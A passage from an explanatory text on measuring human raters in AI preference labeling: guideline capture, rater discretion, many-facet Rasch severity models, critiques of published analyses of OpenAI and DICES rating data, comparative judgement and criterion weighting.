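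| The same training, then a different game | 10 | Choices moved towards partial return (p < 0.01) but not towards low regret |
| Only the wording of the question | 9 | A small move towards partial return (p < 0.05); no significant move towards low regret |

The control question in the last row was "Which path do you prefer?" and the alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. In another version of the game, with an element of chance, a question meant to move people towards a third standard moved them significantly towards low regret instead. Guideline authors can't assume that rewording a question will have the intended effect. With nine or ten people in a group, though, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

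Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this training as a way to improve RLHF, and for their purpose it is. Everyone in the study had learned the same scoring rules, so there was a correct answer about what they wanted, and choices that fit the preference model better often helped a system recover it. No such rules exist for what a tenant wants from a chatbot, so the same training would make labels easier to fit, but that would not show that they matched the tenant's wishes any better.

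### What a guideline leaves open

Buyl and colleagues looked at the opposite problem, which is how much a set of principles leaves to the rater. They call this room discretion, and they borrow the idea from legal theory, where judges have to decide cases that the rules don't settle. Their method takes a pair of responses and asks, for each principle separately, which response follows it better or whether it makes no difference. The pair then falls into one of three groups:

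- *consensus*, if at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other;
- *conflict*, if two principles favor different responses;
- *indifference*, if no principle favors either.

Only consensus settles the choice. Their list includes being as helpful as possible and not appearing to give official professional advice, so the deposit question would probably be a conflict. Two correct answers that differ only in phrasing would be a case of indifference.

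For consensus pairs, the researchers count how often the rater chose against the consensus, and call that share arbitrariness. For conflicts, they take two principles at a time and calculate how often the rater sided with each. Suppose "avoid harm" and "be helpful" favor different responses in 200 pairs, and raters choose the harmless response in 150. "Avoid harm" then has a win rate of 75%. The researchers combine these results into a single ranking by fitting a Bradley-Terry model with principles in place of responses. Each principle gets a priority score, and a 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between two scores.

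They applied this to 2,354 comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles were 21 seed statements from Anthropic's later public input exercise. Between 15% and 20% of pairs were conflicts, and the rest were consensus or indifference. Each principle alone made no difference to more than half of the pairs.

When there was a consensus, human raters went against it in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate was 14.4% for raters' general preference, 20.0% when they judged helpfulness and 14.0% when they judged safety. No principle won every conflict. Anthropic's raters most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low, as one would expect in a task about avoiding harm.

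The PKU-SafeRLHF labels also show that asking raters about one quality gives a noticeably different ranking of principles from asking which response is better. Buyl and colleagues compared the order of priorities behind raters' general preferences with the orders behind their helpfulness and safety judgments. About 26% of pairs of principles were in the opposite order for helpfulness and about 32% for safety, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the general preferences were closer to helpfulness.

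Buyl and colleagues conclude that raters have too much discretion and often use it arbitrarily. The percentages are weaker evidence of arbitrariness than they appear. The researchers applied these principles to the data afterwards, and the raters never saw them. Anthropic had largely told its crowdworkers to use their own idea of harmlessness, so a rater who went against the list wasn't disobeying instructions. The list has nothing about clear or concise writing, so a rater who chose a response because it was better written would count as arbitrary. Some of these consensuses may also come from a single principle, since one is enough if the other 20 are indifferent.

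The language model GPT-4o judged which response followed each principle better, and some of its judgments are odd. In one published example, a user wants to invent work experience for a résumé. The rater preferred a reply asking whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things on it, and rejected an offer to help fix it. GPT-4o judged the preferred reply better at avoiding professional advice, and the rejected one more helpful and less threatening. Such errors inflate the measured arbitrariness. If GPT-4o named the wrong response in 10% of consensus cases, regardless of whether the rater departed from the consensus, a measured rate of 28.9% would correspond to a true rate of about 24%. The researchers acknowledge that judging even a single principle can take discretion.

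Their first claim is stronger. The figures describe how much 21 borrowed principles would leave undecided. A real guideline would leave a different amount, but a longer list of principles won't necessarily settle the rest. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles reduces indifference but will probably create more conflicts, while narrowing each principle reduces conflicts but may bring the indifference back. Razeghi adds that a tie-breaking rule or the way a company combines votes can supply the missing judgment. The labels may then appear to follow from the principles, even though somebody made the real decision elsewhere.

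A company can run the same analysis on the actual clauses of its own guideline. It should have people check a sample of the model's verdicts, and it should report how many clauses each consensus is based on.

### A randomized test of a guideline

Sorting pairs by principle shows where a guideline could decide the label. A company can test whether it does by giving different raters different instructions and comparing their labels.

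1. Ask a pilot group with no guideline to judge a large sample of pairs. Keep 150 on which at least 20% of the group chose the less popular response, and add 50 on which nearly everyone agreed.
2. Have the guideline author record which response the full guideline favors in each pair, before seeing any results.
3. Recruit 60 new raters who have never worked under the guideline. Assign 20 at random to no guideline beyond the question "Which response is better?", 20 to a half-page version and 20 to the full document.
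4. Keep everything else the same, including the pay, the screen and what raters hear about the purpose of the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training a system.
5. Test whether raters understood what they read, but keep everyone in the main analysis. Dropping people who failed a test on the full guideline would leave an unusually careful group to compare with everyone else.

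This comes to 12,000 judgments. At two minutes each and $20 an hour, wages would be about $8,000, which is small compared with the $500,000 labeling contract that Lambert describes.

The main result is the share of raters who chose the response the guideline favors, averaged over the contested pairs, under the full guideline minus the same share under none. Suppose the 20 raters in each group judged the deposit pair like this:

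| | No guideline | Half page | Full guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the cautious response | 40% | 55% | 90% |
| Chance that two such raters would disagree | 48% | 50% | 18% |

The guideline moved this label by 50 points, 35 of which came from material only in the full version. The company can find the clause responsible by running another group with the lawyer rule removed.

One pair of responses proves little with groups this small. If 10 of 20 raters choose the cautious response without a guideline and 16 of 20 choose it with one, the difference isn't significant on Fisher's exact test (p is about 0.10), though it would be if 17 did (p is about 0.04). Averaging the size of the shifts while ignoring their direction is also a mistake. Two groups of 20 with identical instructions will differ by about 13 points on average on an evenly split pair by chance, so a useless guideline would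 seem to have an effect. If shifts towards the guideline count as positive and shifts away from it as negative, chance differences tend to cancel.

A rater who likes directness will favor it in pair after pair, so her 200 answers are not independent. A simple way to account for this is to randomly reassign raters to the groups several thousand times, keeping each rater's answers together, and count how often the recalculated shift is at least as large as the real one.

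Raters with no guideline still bring habits from other projects and guesses about what the company wants, so their labels are not a neutral standard either. The test measures how much the guideline changes labels, but whether the change is an improvement depends on what users would choose. If 30% of tenants want the cautious response, the full guideline moved raters from 10 points away from that share to 60, which is guideline capture. If 85% of tenants want it, the guideline moved raters from 45 points away to 5, and the company should keep it.

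### Why capture and excess discretion need opposite remedies

People usually respond to low agreement by writing more rules. That is sensible if raters have too much discretion, so that the label depends on which rater happened to get the pair. Suppose the full guideline hardly changes the labels and raters still split evenly on deposit questions. If the project is meant to apply the company's rule, the guideline's author should state which consideration takes priority, or add a tie-breaking rule and some varied examples. If it is meant to learn what tenants think, the money is better spent on more raters per pair than on more rules.

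Under guideline capture, raters agree because they are all following a clause that users would reject. The guideline's writer should cut the clause, narrow it or leave the decision to users. Adding detail to the clause makes the problem worse, though each revision will look like progress because agreement and gold-label scores will rise.

A single guideline can have both problems. In the deposit project, the lawyer rule might override tenants' preference for a direct answer about scuffed walls, where the answer is usually simple. The same document might leave raters to guess which response to prefer when one is clearer but the other gives the correct deadline for returning a deposit. The author would need to limit the lawyer rule to cases where a mistake could be costly, and add a rule that a response with the wrong deadline loses the comparison however well it reads.

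## Measuring severity on rating scales

Raters can read a guideline the same way and still differ in how harshly they score. In a 2001 exam in German as a foreign language, two trained raters marked the same 21 essays on a four-level scale and agreed on only five. Whenever they disagreed, Rater 13 gave a lower level than Rater 03. They ranked the essays in a broadly similar order, so much of their disagreement came from Rater 13 being harsher.

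The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners, uses data from 18 essay raters to show that agreement figures don't measure severity. Raters 13 and 16 agreed on 12 of 20 essays, the second-highest agreement among the 14 pairs in the guide, but they were also the two harshest raters. A project that selected raters by agreement would have kept both.

When raters give scores on a scale, a project can estimate each rater's severity and correct for it. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989, extending earlier work by Georg Rasch. A facet is anything that affects scores systematically, such as the rater or the criterion.

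### Splitting a rating into its parts

The model describes how a rater chooses between neighboring scores, such as 3 and 4:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = output quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. The left side is therefore the logarithm of the odds of the higher score over the lower one, measured in logits. Adding one logit to the right side multiplies those odds by about 2.7, as an extra point does in the Bradley-Terry model.

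- *Output quality* belongs to the response, and is the number the project usually wants.
- *Criterion difficulty* is how hard it is to score well on a criterion. In the German exam, essays earned high marks for overall impression more easily than for language.
- *Rater severity* is a rater's reluctance to give high scores, whatever the response or criterion.
- The *threshold* is how hard it is to move up to score k from the score below. The two scores are equally likely when quality minus difficulty minus severity equals the threshold.

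The Rasch model estimates the size of each step on the scale from the data, so the thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. Averaging raw scores treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

Software such as Facets, or the free R package TAM, estimates the values that best fit the recorded ratings. As with Bradley-Terry scores, only differences matter, so the analyst has to choose a zero. Analysts usually set the average rater severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero. A rater with a severity of +0.5 is then half a logit harsher than the average rater in that analysis.

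### A gap that comes from the raters

Suppose raters mark responses as pass or fail on one criterion of average difficulty. A pass-fail scale has a single threshold, which can be set to zero. Suppose also that a response has a quality of 0.8 logits. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right side of the equation is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which the sigmoid converts to a 79% chance of a pass. For a harsh rater with a severity of +0.5, it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which gives a 57% chance.

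Suppose a company compares two AI systems, Alder and Birch, whose responses all have this same quality. The lenient rater judges 80% of Alder's responses and the harsh rater judges the other 20%. For Birch, the shares are reversed. Alder's expected pass rate is 0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 57%, or 74%, and Birch's is 62%. The company would probably choose Alder, although its 12-point lead comes entirely from how the responses were divided between the raters. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

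There are two ways to avoid this. One is to give each rater the same share of each system's responses, in which case both systems would score 68%. The other is to have the raters judge some of the same responses, so that the Rasch model can estimate the difference between them. If both raters judged the same 200 responses, the expected results would be:

| | Harsh rater passes | Harsh rater fails |
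|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater passes | 90 | 67 |
| Lenient rater fails | 25 | 18 |

The responses that both raters passed or both failed don't show who is harsher. Of the other 92, the lenient rater alone passed 67 and the harsh rater alone passed 25. The ratio is about 2.7, and its natural logarithm, about 1, is the difference between their severities. Under the Rasch model, the quality of the responses cancels out of this ratio, so the project can measure the difference in severity without knowing how good the shared responses are.

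With the average severity set to zero, the raters' severities are −0.5 and +0.5. The software then estimates the quality that would produce a 74% pass rate from Alder's mixture of raters and the quality that would produce a 62% pass rate from Birch's. Both estimates are 0.8. Language examiners often convert such estimates back to the original scale as "fair scores", the scores expected from a rater of average severity. The fair pass rate is 69% for both Alder and Birch.

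This correction can affect decisions. In the German exam, one candidate's average of 4.33 would have rounded down to level 4, but the fair score of 4.84 would have earned level 5, the highest.

### Designing the overlap

Severity and quality cannot be separated unless there is some overlap in what the raters judge, which is called linking. If the lenient rater judges only Alder's responses and the harsh rater judges only Birch's, higher ratings for Alder could mean that Alder is better or that its rater is more lenient. Adding one logit to both the lenient rater's severity and the quality of everything she judged would leave every predicted rating unchanged.

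Raters can be linked indirectly. If Ana shares responses with Ben, and Ben shares others with Chloe, the model can compare Ana with Chloe. In the German exam, two raters marked each essay, but those pairs alone would have left the raters in three groups that shared no essays with each other. The organizers therefore had Rater 06 mark two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles, and those 34 essays put all 18 raters on one scale.

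A connected design may still give imprecise estimates. In the example with 200 shared responses, the estimated difference of 1 logit has a 95% margin of error of about 0.46. With 50 shared responses, the margin is about 0.9, so the two raters can barely be told apart. Uncertainty also builds up along a chain of raters. If each of four links has a margin of 0.46, the estimated difference between the raters at the two ends has a margin of about 0.9.

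Most projects can measure severity simply by giving every rater the same set of responses, mixed in with ordinary work so that nobody treats it as a test. The set should cover the project's main topics and a wide range of quality. It can be smaller if raters score several criteria or use a longer scale, because those scores provide more information about each rater than pass-fail marks do.

Treating several ratings of the same response as independent evidence also makes quality estimates look more precise than they are, as Song, LeBeau and Lee (2021) explain in *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation*. The hierarchical rater model, a more elaborate method, corrects for this. In their simulations it beat a standard model with no rater terms, but they had generated the ratings with the hierarchical model, which gave it an advantage.

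### Erratic raters and cautious raters

A rater's severity can be corrected only if it is fairly steady. Fit statistics measure this by comparing the rater's actual scores with the scores the model predicts. For each rating, the software divides the difference by the standard deviation the model predicts and squares the result. *Outfit* is the plain average of these squares. *Infit* is a weighted average that gives less influence to ratings whose outcome was nearly certain.

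Both statistics should be close to 1. Suppose a rater judges 100 good responses, and the model predicts a 95% chance that she will pass each one. Each pass adds about 0.05 to the total and each failure adds 19, so the expected five failures produce an average of 1. If she fails ten and offsets this by passing weak responses elsewhere, her average on the good ones is almost 2. Linacre suggests accepting values between 0.5 and 1.5, while other researchers prefer about 0.7 to 1.3. Values well below 1 mean that the ratings are suspiciously predictable, perhaps because she rates cautiously or copies a colleague.

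A project should use thresholds, estimated separately for each rater, to detect centrality, the tendency to favor the middle of the scale. Jin and Eckes (2022) found infit unsuitable for this purpose. Suppose two raters have the same severity and use a scale from 1 to 4, but the first has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1 and the second at −3, 0 and 3. A strong response, with a quality of 2 logits, has a 70% chance of getting the top score from the first rater but only 24% from the second. A weak response, at −2 logits, has the same chances of getting the bottom score. The second rater gives either response a 2 or a 3 about three quarters of the time.

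Widely spaced thresholds are therefore a sign of centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write at one point that raters with this tendency have compressed thresholds, but their index treats a wide spread as a sign of centrality. The index agrees with Margaret Wu's simulations in *Some IRT-based analyses for interpreting rater effects*, part of the journal issue that Eckes (2017) introduces in *Rater effects*.

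Wu also warns against assuming that the rater who differs most from the others is the worst. A rater who is unusually good at telling strong essays from weak ones will give lower scores than her colleagues to the weak essays and higher scores to the strong ones. A manager who only compares raters with one another might send her for retraining. In Wu's data from a university entrance exam, four of the 20 raters separated strong and weak essays far more sharply than the rest.

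The standard Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity is the same for every response. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, list these among the assumptions that often fail in practice, and propose a model in which a rater can be harsher on some subjects than on others or be influenced by the previous subject. Such models need more data, so a reasonable start for an ordinary rating project is to fit the standard model and then check whether a rater's errors cluster in one topic or criterion. Detecting drift also requires repeated items.

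### OpenAI's summarization data

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the method on news summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project, which raters had scored from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Fifteen raters had judged summaries from what the paper treats as 19 systems: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article.

The weighted kappas of 0.31 to 0.50 were low partly because many raters gave so many 7s that chance matches were likely. Pairs of raters gave identical scores for accuracy 68.5% of the time.

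The many-facet analysis was more useful for assessing individual raters. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10 was severe and also strongly favored the middle of the scale. With these results, a manager would know which raters to talk to and which problems to discuss.

The adjustment also changed the order of the systems. Google's T5 had the highest average raw score among the language models, followed by a model trained on reference summaries from the same news collection and then one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other model and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresented the systems, and that some had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

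This result would be important because it suggests that raw averages undervalued training on human feedback. But the new ranking is uncertain, mainly because the researchers fitted a separate model for each system, and each fit sets the average severity of its own raters to zero. Suppose Ana and Ben judge a system called Alder, while Ben and Chloe judge another called Birch. On a common scale, the severities of Ana, Ben and Chloe are −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5 logits. Fitting Alder alone leaves Ana at −0.5 and Ben at +0.5, but fitting Birch alone moves Ben to −0.5 and Chloe to +0.5. Everything from Birch then appears one logit worse than it is, which is the kind of gap the adjustment was supposed to remove.

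Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, faced a similar problem when they compared a scale fitted to people's hate speech ratings with one fitted to AI ratings. They shifted one scale by a constant so that the same survey question had the same difficulty on both before comparing the rest. Ranking the 19 systems by average quality requires a link of this kind, or good evidence that the scales already share the same zero. In the published plots, the same rater's estimated severity varies from system to system, which could result from real changes in the rater's behavior, small samples or shifting zeros.

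The way OpenAI assigned the work raises another doubt, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A harsh rater would therefore have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Alder and Birch, by contrast, got different pass rates only because each had a different mixture of raters. With nearly balanced assignments, severity should largely cancel out when the raw averages are compared, and removing it shouldn't change the ranking much. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that severe and central raters, including Rater 10, scored one of the human-feedback models. If Rater 10 also scored the competing summaries of the same articles, that rater's involvement can't explain much of the model's low raw position.

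Some of the movement in rank also occurred before the researchers adjusted for severity. Their intermediate model, which converted scores to logits but had no terms for raters, was enough to move a human-feedback model from third place to second among the language models. The final model added six thresholds for each rater, with an average of only about 22 ratings per rater and system. Because so many scores were 7, the lower thresholds must have been estimated from very little data.

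A joint analysis of all the summaries would be more convincing. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include a term for each system in one model but couldn't estimate it, probably because every summary belongs to exactly one system. Raising a system's term by one logit and lowering the quality of all its summaries by one logit would leave every prediction unchanged. An analyst can avoid this problem by leaving out the system term, estimating the quality of every summary on one scale and then averaging the estimates by system.

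Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a model of this form to eight people's ratings of a different set of 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems. The model had terms for the summary, the rater, the criterion and the thresholds. Its estimates separated better summaries from worse ones with a reliability of 0.86, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The same model could also be used to rank the systems, though that wasn't their purpose.

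Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. The evidence that OpenAI's raters differed in severity is fairly good, because several of them were consistently harsh or lenient across many systems, but there is much weaker evidence that models trained with human feedback deserved first place.

### When a severe rater flags less

In the equation, severity is reluctance to give a high score. If a high score means a good summary, a severe rater is hard to please. But the word "severe" can mislead readers of studies of harmful content. If a high score means a hateful comment, a severe rater seldom calls anything hateful, and most people would call that rater tolerant.

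Sachdeva and Boudol use the second convention. Their data come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments, with higher answers meaning more hatred. In their analysis, a rater with high severity flags fewer comments. A company that assumed "severe" raters flag more could recruit them to make its moderation stricter and end up making it looser. It is safer to report which raters flag most and which flag least.

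### Safety ratings and trained essay raters

The same caution applies to the DICES dataset, in which raters judged the safety of conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke unsafe replies. In one version, 123 raters, balanced by gender and by race or ethnicity, each judged all 350 conversations, so linking the raters is not a problem.

Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, fitted a many-facet Rasch model to a random sample of five raters and 100 conversations. The raters had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions, such as whether the chatbot's replies were biased or contained misinformation. Estimated severity ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, and the rater with the highest estimate, R5, reported the least harm. This difference of 2.49 logits means that the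 odds of giving the more worried of two neighboring answers differed by a factor of about 12 between the most and least severe raters.

All five raters had infit values between 0.89 and 1.16, so each seemed to apply their own standard consistently. Yet pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time. Judged by agreement alone, their work would have looked careless. "Unsure" was never the most likely answer at any level of harm, so the middle option added little.

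A single severity figure for each rater hides differences between questions, because the six questions don't all measure the same thing. The answers from raters R2 and R4 had a correlation of 0.79 on political affiliation but −0.17 on whether the conversation broke the policy guidelines. A rater who is strict about politics and lenient about policy would get a moderate overall severity that describes neither judgment well. Reporting results for each question separately would be safer.

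Five raters are also too few to describe a pool of 123, let alone differences between its demographic groups. The article interprets one statistic as showing at least ten distinct levels of severity, but five raters can have at most five. It also contains passages about scientists and a nine-point scale, left over from a different dataset, so its figures need checking before use.

Professional essay scoring is a useful comparison because testing organizations take much more care with their raters. According to Song and colleagues, large programs train raters extensively, have senior raters re-score some of their work, and mix in essays with known scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects in very large, experienced pools. Trained raters in smaller pools can still differ a lot.

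| Raters | Range of severity | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 18 trained raters of German essays (Council of Europe) | 4.64 logits | About a third of the range among candidates; up to 1.23 points on a four-level scale |
| 20 raters of university entrance essays (Wu) | 1.35 logits | Just over one point on a scale from 0 to 8 |
| 5 raters of chatbot safety (Niu and colleagues) | 2.49 logits | Wider than the range among conversations, about 1.7 logits |

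The last column is more informative than the middle one, which doesn't rank the three groups fairly because a logit in one analysis needn't equal a logit in another, and a larger group is more likely to include extreme raters. In the German exam, the candidates varied about three times as much as the raters. In the DICES sample, the raters varied more than the conversations, so a safety score depended heavily on who gave it. The conversations were all of one provocative kind, which probably reduced how much they varied.

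Training doesn't reliably remove such differences. The German essay raters had extensive training, yet Eckes found in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* that raters in the exam's writing and speaking sections differed strongly in severity, though they were fairly consistent overall. Having two people score each essay helps because a harsh rater and a lenient one partly offset each other. In Song and colleagues' simulations, double scoring reduced the damage from rater effects.

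Whether a project should subtract severity depends on whose judgment the labels are meant to represent. The correction makes sense if raters are applying a company's rule, but DICES was designed to record different views of safety. Niu and colleagues accept that R5 may have a different idea of harm, and removing that difference would defeat the dataset's purpose.

### A standard the whole pool shares

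All these severity figures compare raters with one another. If every rater had been one logit harsher, the software would still set their average severity to zero and would instead estimate every response as one logit worse. The predicted ratings and fit statistics would be the same whether the model attributed the lower ratings to harsher raters or to worse responses. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) describes Rasch measurement as examining raters "within a normative framework", which means it compares them with the group's own norm.

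The estimated quality of a response also depends on who rates it. Cong and colleagues compared people's quality estimates for the 1,600 summaries with those from a fixed panel of seven AI models. The rank correlation was 0.41 when the human estimates came from three experts and five crowdworkers, and 0.69 when they came from the experts alone. The summaries and the AI ratings were the same both times, so removing the crowdworkers must have changed what counted as a good summary.

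The Council of Europe's guide recommends using benchmark ratings if there is reason to think a whole group of raters is too harsh or too lenient. These are scores from outside the group, usually ones that experts have agreed on. But Wu points out that experts disagree too, so the choice of benchmarks is somewhat arbitrary. In a rating project, the benchmarks are often the guideline author's gold labels, which can't reveal guideline capture.

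Unlike shared harshness, which preserves the order of the responses, guideline capture can reverse it. Suppose tenants would put direct answers about deposits at +1 logit and cautious answers at −1, but the lawyer rule leads 19 of 20 raters to do the opposite when they mark thousands of answers as pass or fail. The Rasch model will estimate a quality close to +1 for the cautious answers and −1 for the direct ones. The 19 raters will have nearly equal severities and fit statistics close to 1 because they share a standard.

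The twentieth rater judges answers as tenants would. Her predicted pass rate for the direct answers is 27%, but she passes 73% of them. Her fit statistics are about 2.1, well above the usual limit of 1.5, so a project that removes misfitting raters would drop the only one who shares the users' standard.

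## What severity does to choices between two responses

Most reward models learn from choices between two responses, where a rater's severity matters much less than on a rating scale. Cambridge Assessment's *Summary of rank ordering and paired comparisons research* gives an example from school exams. A severe judge might think two pieces of work both deserve a B, and a lenient judge might think both deserve an A, yet they may still agree on which is better.

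### Why a constant severity cancels

Suppose a rater's impression of a response is its quality, minus her severity, plus a random error:

impression of A = quality of A − severity + error A

impression of B = quality of B − severity + error B

She chooses whichever response makes the better impression, so only the difference matters:

impression of A − impression of B = quality of A − quality of B + error A − error B

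Severity appears in the first two lines and cancels in the third. If the difference between the errors follows a logistic distribution, the chance that she chooses A is the sigmoid of the quality gap, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a lenient rater has a severity of −0.5 and a harsh one has +0.5, while response A has a quality of 0.8 logits and response B has −0.2. The lenient rater would pass A 79% of the time and B 57%, while the harsh rater would pass A 57% of the time and B 33%. If asked to choose between the two responses, each rater would pick A 73% of the time.

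The idea that a rater's severity cancels when she compares two responses goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. His *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) noted that someone in a generous mood will think better than usual of both handwriting samples in front of them, and treated this as a correlation between two errors. *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (Andrich, 1978) gave each person a separate term and showed that it cancels. It also showed that pass-or-fail marks can give the same result under the Rasch model. If a rater passes only one of responses A and B, the chance that she passed A depends only on the difference in quality between them. Pass-or-fail marks need this calculation to remove severity, but a direct comparison already excludes it, even if no two raters see the same pair.

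Under Andrich's result, different groups produce the same scale only if they agree on how far apart the items are. Thurstone also attached a condition, warning about groups "split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against particular features of the work.

### Comparative judgement and its critics

Exam researchers call this method comparative judgement. British exam boards began using it in the 1990s to check that a grade was worth the same whichever board awarded it, according to Bramley's *Paired Comparison Methods* (2007). Before that, judges decided whether each script was above, at or below their own board's standard, which worked only if they had the same standard in mind.

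Scales built from comparative judgements tend to be reliable. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, cite a review of 16 exercises with reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than essay marking usually achieves. This may be partly because severity cancels out, but it may also be because many judges see each script, whereas ordinary marking involves one or two people. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, a reanalysis of published studies, found that simple raw scores did worse than the statistical model's scores in only about a fifth of cases, although other researchers have credited the model for the reliability.

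Kelly and colleagues object mainly to two claims by the method's advocates. The first is that people are better at comparing things than at judging them singly. Advocates often cite the psychologist Donald Laming, who did argue this but also thought comparisons were "little better than ordinal" and that people making them were easily swayed.

The second claim is that comparisons are valid because they pool the views of experts. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which students and teachers compared reports of a chemistry experiment, with students valuing factual recall and teachers valuing scientific explanation. Both groups produced reliable scales, at 0.89 and 0.87, so the reliability figures were no basis for choosing between them. Jones and Inglis (2023) replied in *The validity of comparative judgement*, where they summarized a decade of research findings. Such findings can support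 particular uses of the method, but someone still has to decide whose idea of quality to use.

### What a comparison doesn't remove

Severity cancels out only if the rater applies it equally to both responses. Thurstone's judges could take in two handwriting samples at a glance, but Bramley points out that a judge of long scripts has to remember the first while reading the second. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) studied how 300 people read pairs of chatbot responses by blurring the text except where the reader placed the mouse. Readers went back to the prompt or a response in 54% of trials. In the rest they never went back, so a change of mood between the two responses could have affected the choice.

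Severity also matters again if raters can reject both responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from NVIDIA, let raters answer that neither response was valid and excluded those answers. If the harsh and lenient raters rejected every pair in which they would fail both responses, the harsh rater would reject the example pair 28% of the time and the lenient rater 9%. The harsh rater would therefore have less influence on how the reward model ranks poor responses.

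Labels that accept or reject a single response depend fully on the rater's severity, so deriving preferences from these labels can reintroduce the effect of severity. Under PKU-SafeRLHF's ranking rule, for example, a strict rater who flags one doubtful sentence in response A and nothing in response B must prefer B. A more tolerant rater would flag neither response and could choose A.

Ties depend on how large a difference a rater needs before she will state a preference. One common model subtracts this tie width from the quality gap in each direction:

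P(A preferred) = sigmoid(gap − width), P(B preferred) = sigmoid(−gap − width), and the remainder are ties.

Suppose the gap is 0.5 in A's favor. A rater with a width of 0.2 chooses A 57% of the time, B 33%, and calls the rest ties. A second rater, with a width of 1, chooses A 38% of the time, B 18%, and calls 44% ties. If the project discards the ties, A wins 63% of the first rater's remaining choices and 67% of the second's, so the second rater seems to see a larger gap. Exam boards avoided this by forbidding ties and, in some studies, telling judges to toss a coin if they couldn't decide.

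Ratings of how much better one response is than another have a similar problem, because one rater's "slightly better" may be another's "much better". This matters if the training procedure uses those ratings. Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley-Terry penalty by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strong the preference was, which raised a reward model's score on the RewardBench benchmark from 91.5 to 92.7. But if a project used each rater's answers separately, someone who often said "much better" could have up to three times the influence of someone who never did. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging several raters' answers.

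Raters also differ in consistency, which a model can represent by multiplying the quality gap by a number for each rater. With a gap of 1, a rater whose number is 2 chooses the better response 88% of the time, and one whose number is 0.5 does so 62% of the time. A rater who clicks at random has a number of 0, and one who deliberately picks the worse response has a negative number. Ordinary reward model training uses the same number for every rater.

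Finally, a rater may favor the first or second response because of its position, which adds a constant to the log odds. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may have favored what they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. Showing each pair in a random order to each rater would help distinguish these explanations.

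### Criterion weighting

The most important difference between raters that still affects a choice between two responses is how much they care about each criterion. A rater's overall value for a response is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by her weight for that criterion, minus her severity. Suppose response A scores 2 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, while B scores 1 on both. Her severity lowers both values equally, so she prefers A only if she gives helpfulness more weight than safety.

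| Weights for helpfulness and safety | Severity | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 62% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 3 | −1 | −1.5 | 62% |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 0.5 and 1 | 3 | −2 | −1.5 | 38% |

Adding any amount of severity leaves both percentages unchanged. The two raters agree on every score but still tend to choose different responses. A reward model trained on both learns an average of their preferences, which may suit neither rater.

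Guidelines influence choices in the same way. The lawyer rule in the deposit project requires every rater to give caution more weight, so it shifts their choices toward the more cautious response. Switching from ratings to comparisons would do nothing to prevent guideline capture.

Raters who are given no shared standard often disagree about which response is better. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people compared each pair of responses to open-ended requests, and they were divided on many pairs. Differences in priorities can explain this disagreement, but constant severity can't. Random error would also divide raters if the two responses were about equally good.

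### Estimating a rater's weights

To distinguish priorities from random error, a project can fit a logistic regression to each rater's choices:

log odds of choosing A = position effect + helpfulness weight × (A's helpfulness − B's) + safety weight × (A's safety − B's)

The helpfulness and safety scores should come from other people, because a rater who likes a response may raise all her scores for it. The ratio of her weights reflects her priorities, and their overall size reflects how consistently she chooses. A rater with weights of 2 and 1 has the same priorities as one with weights of 1 and 0.5, but she chooses A in the example 73% of the time instead of 62%.

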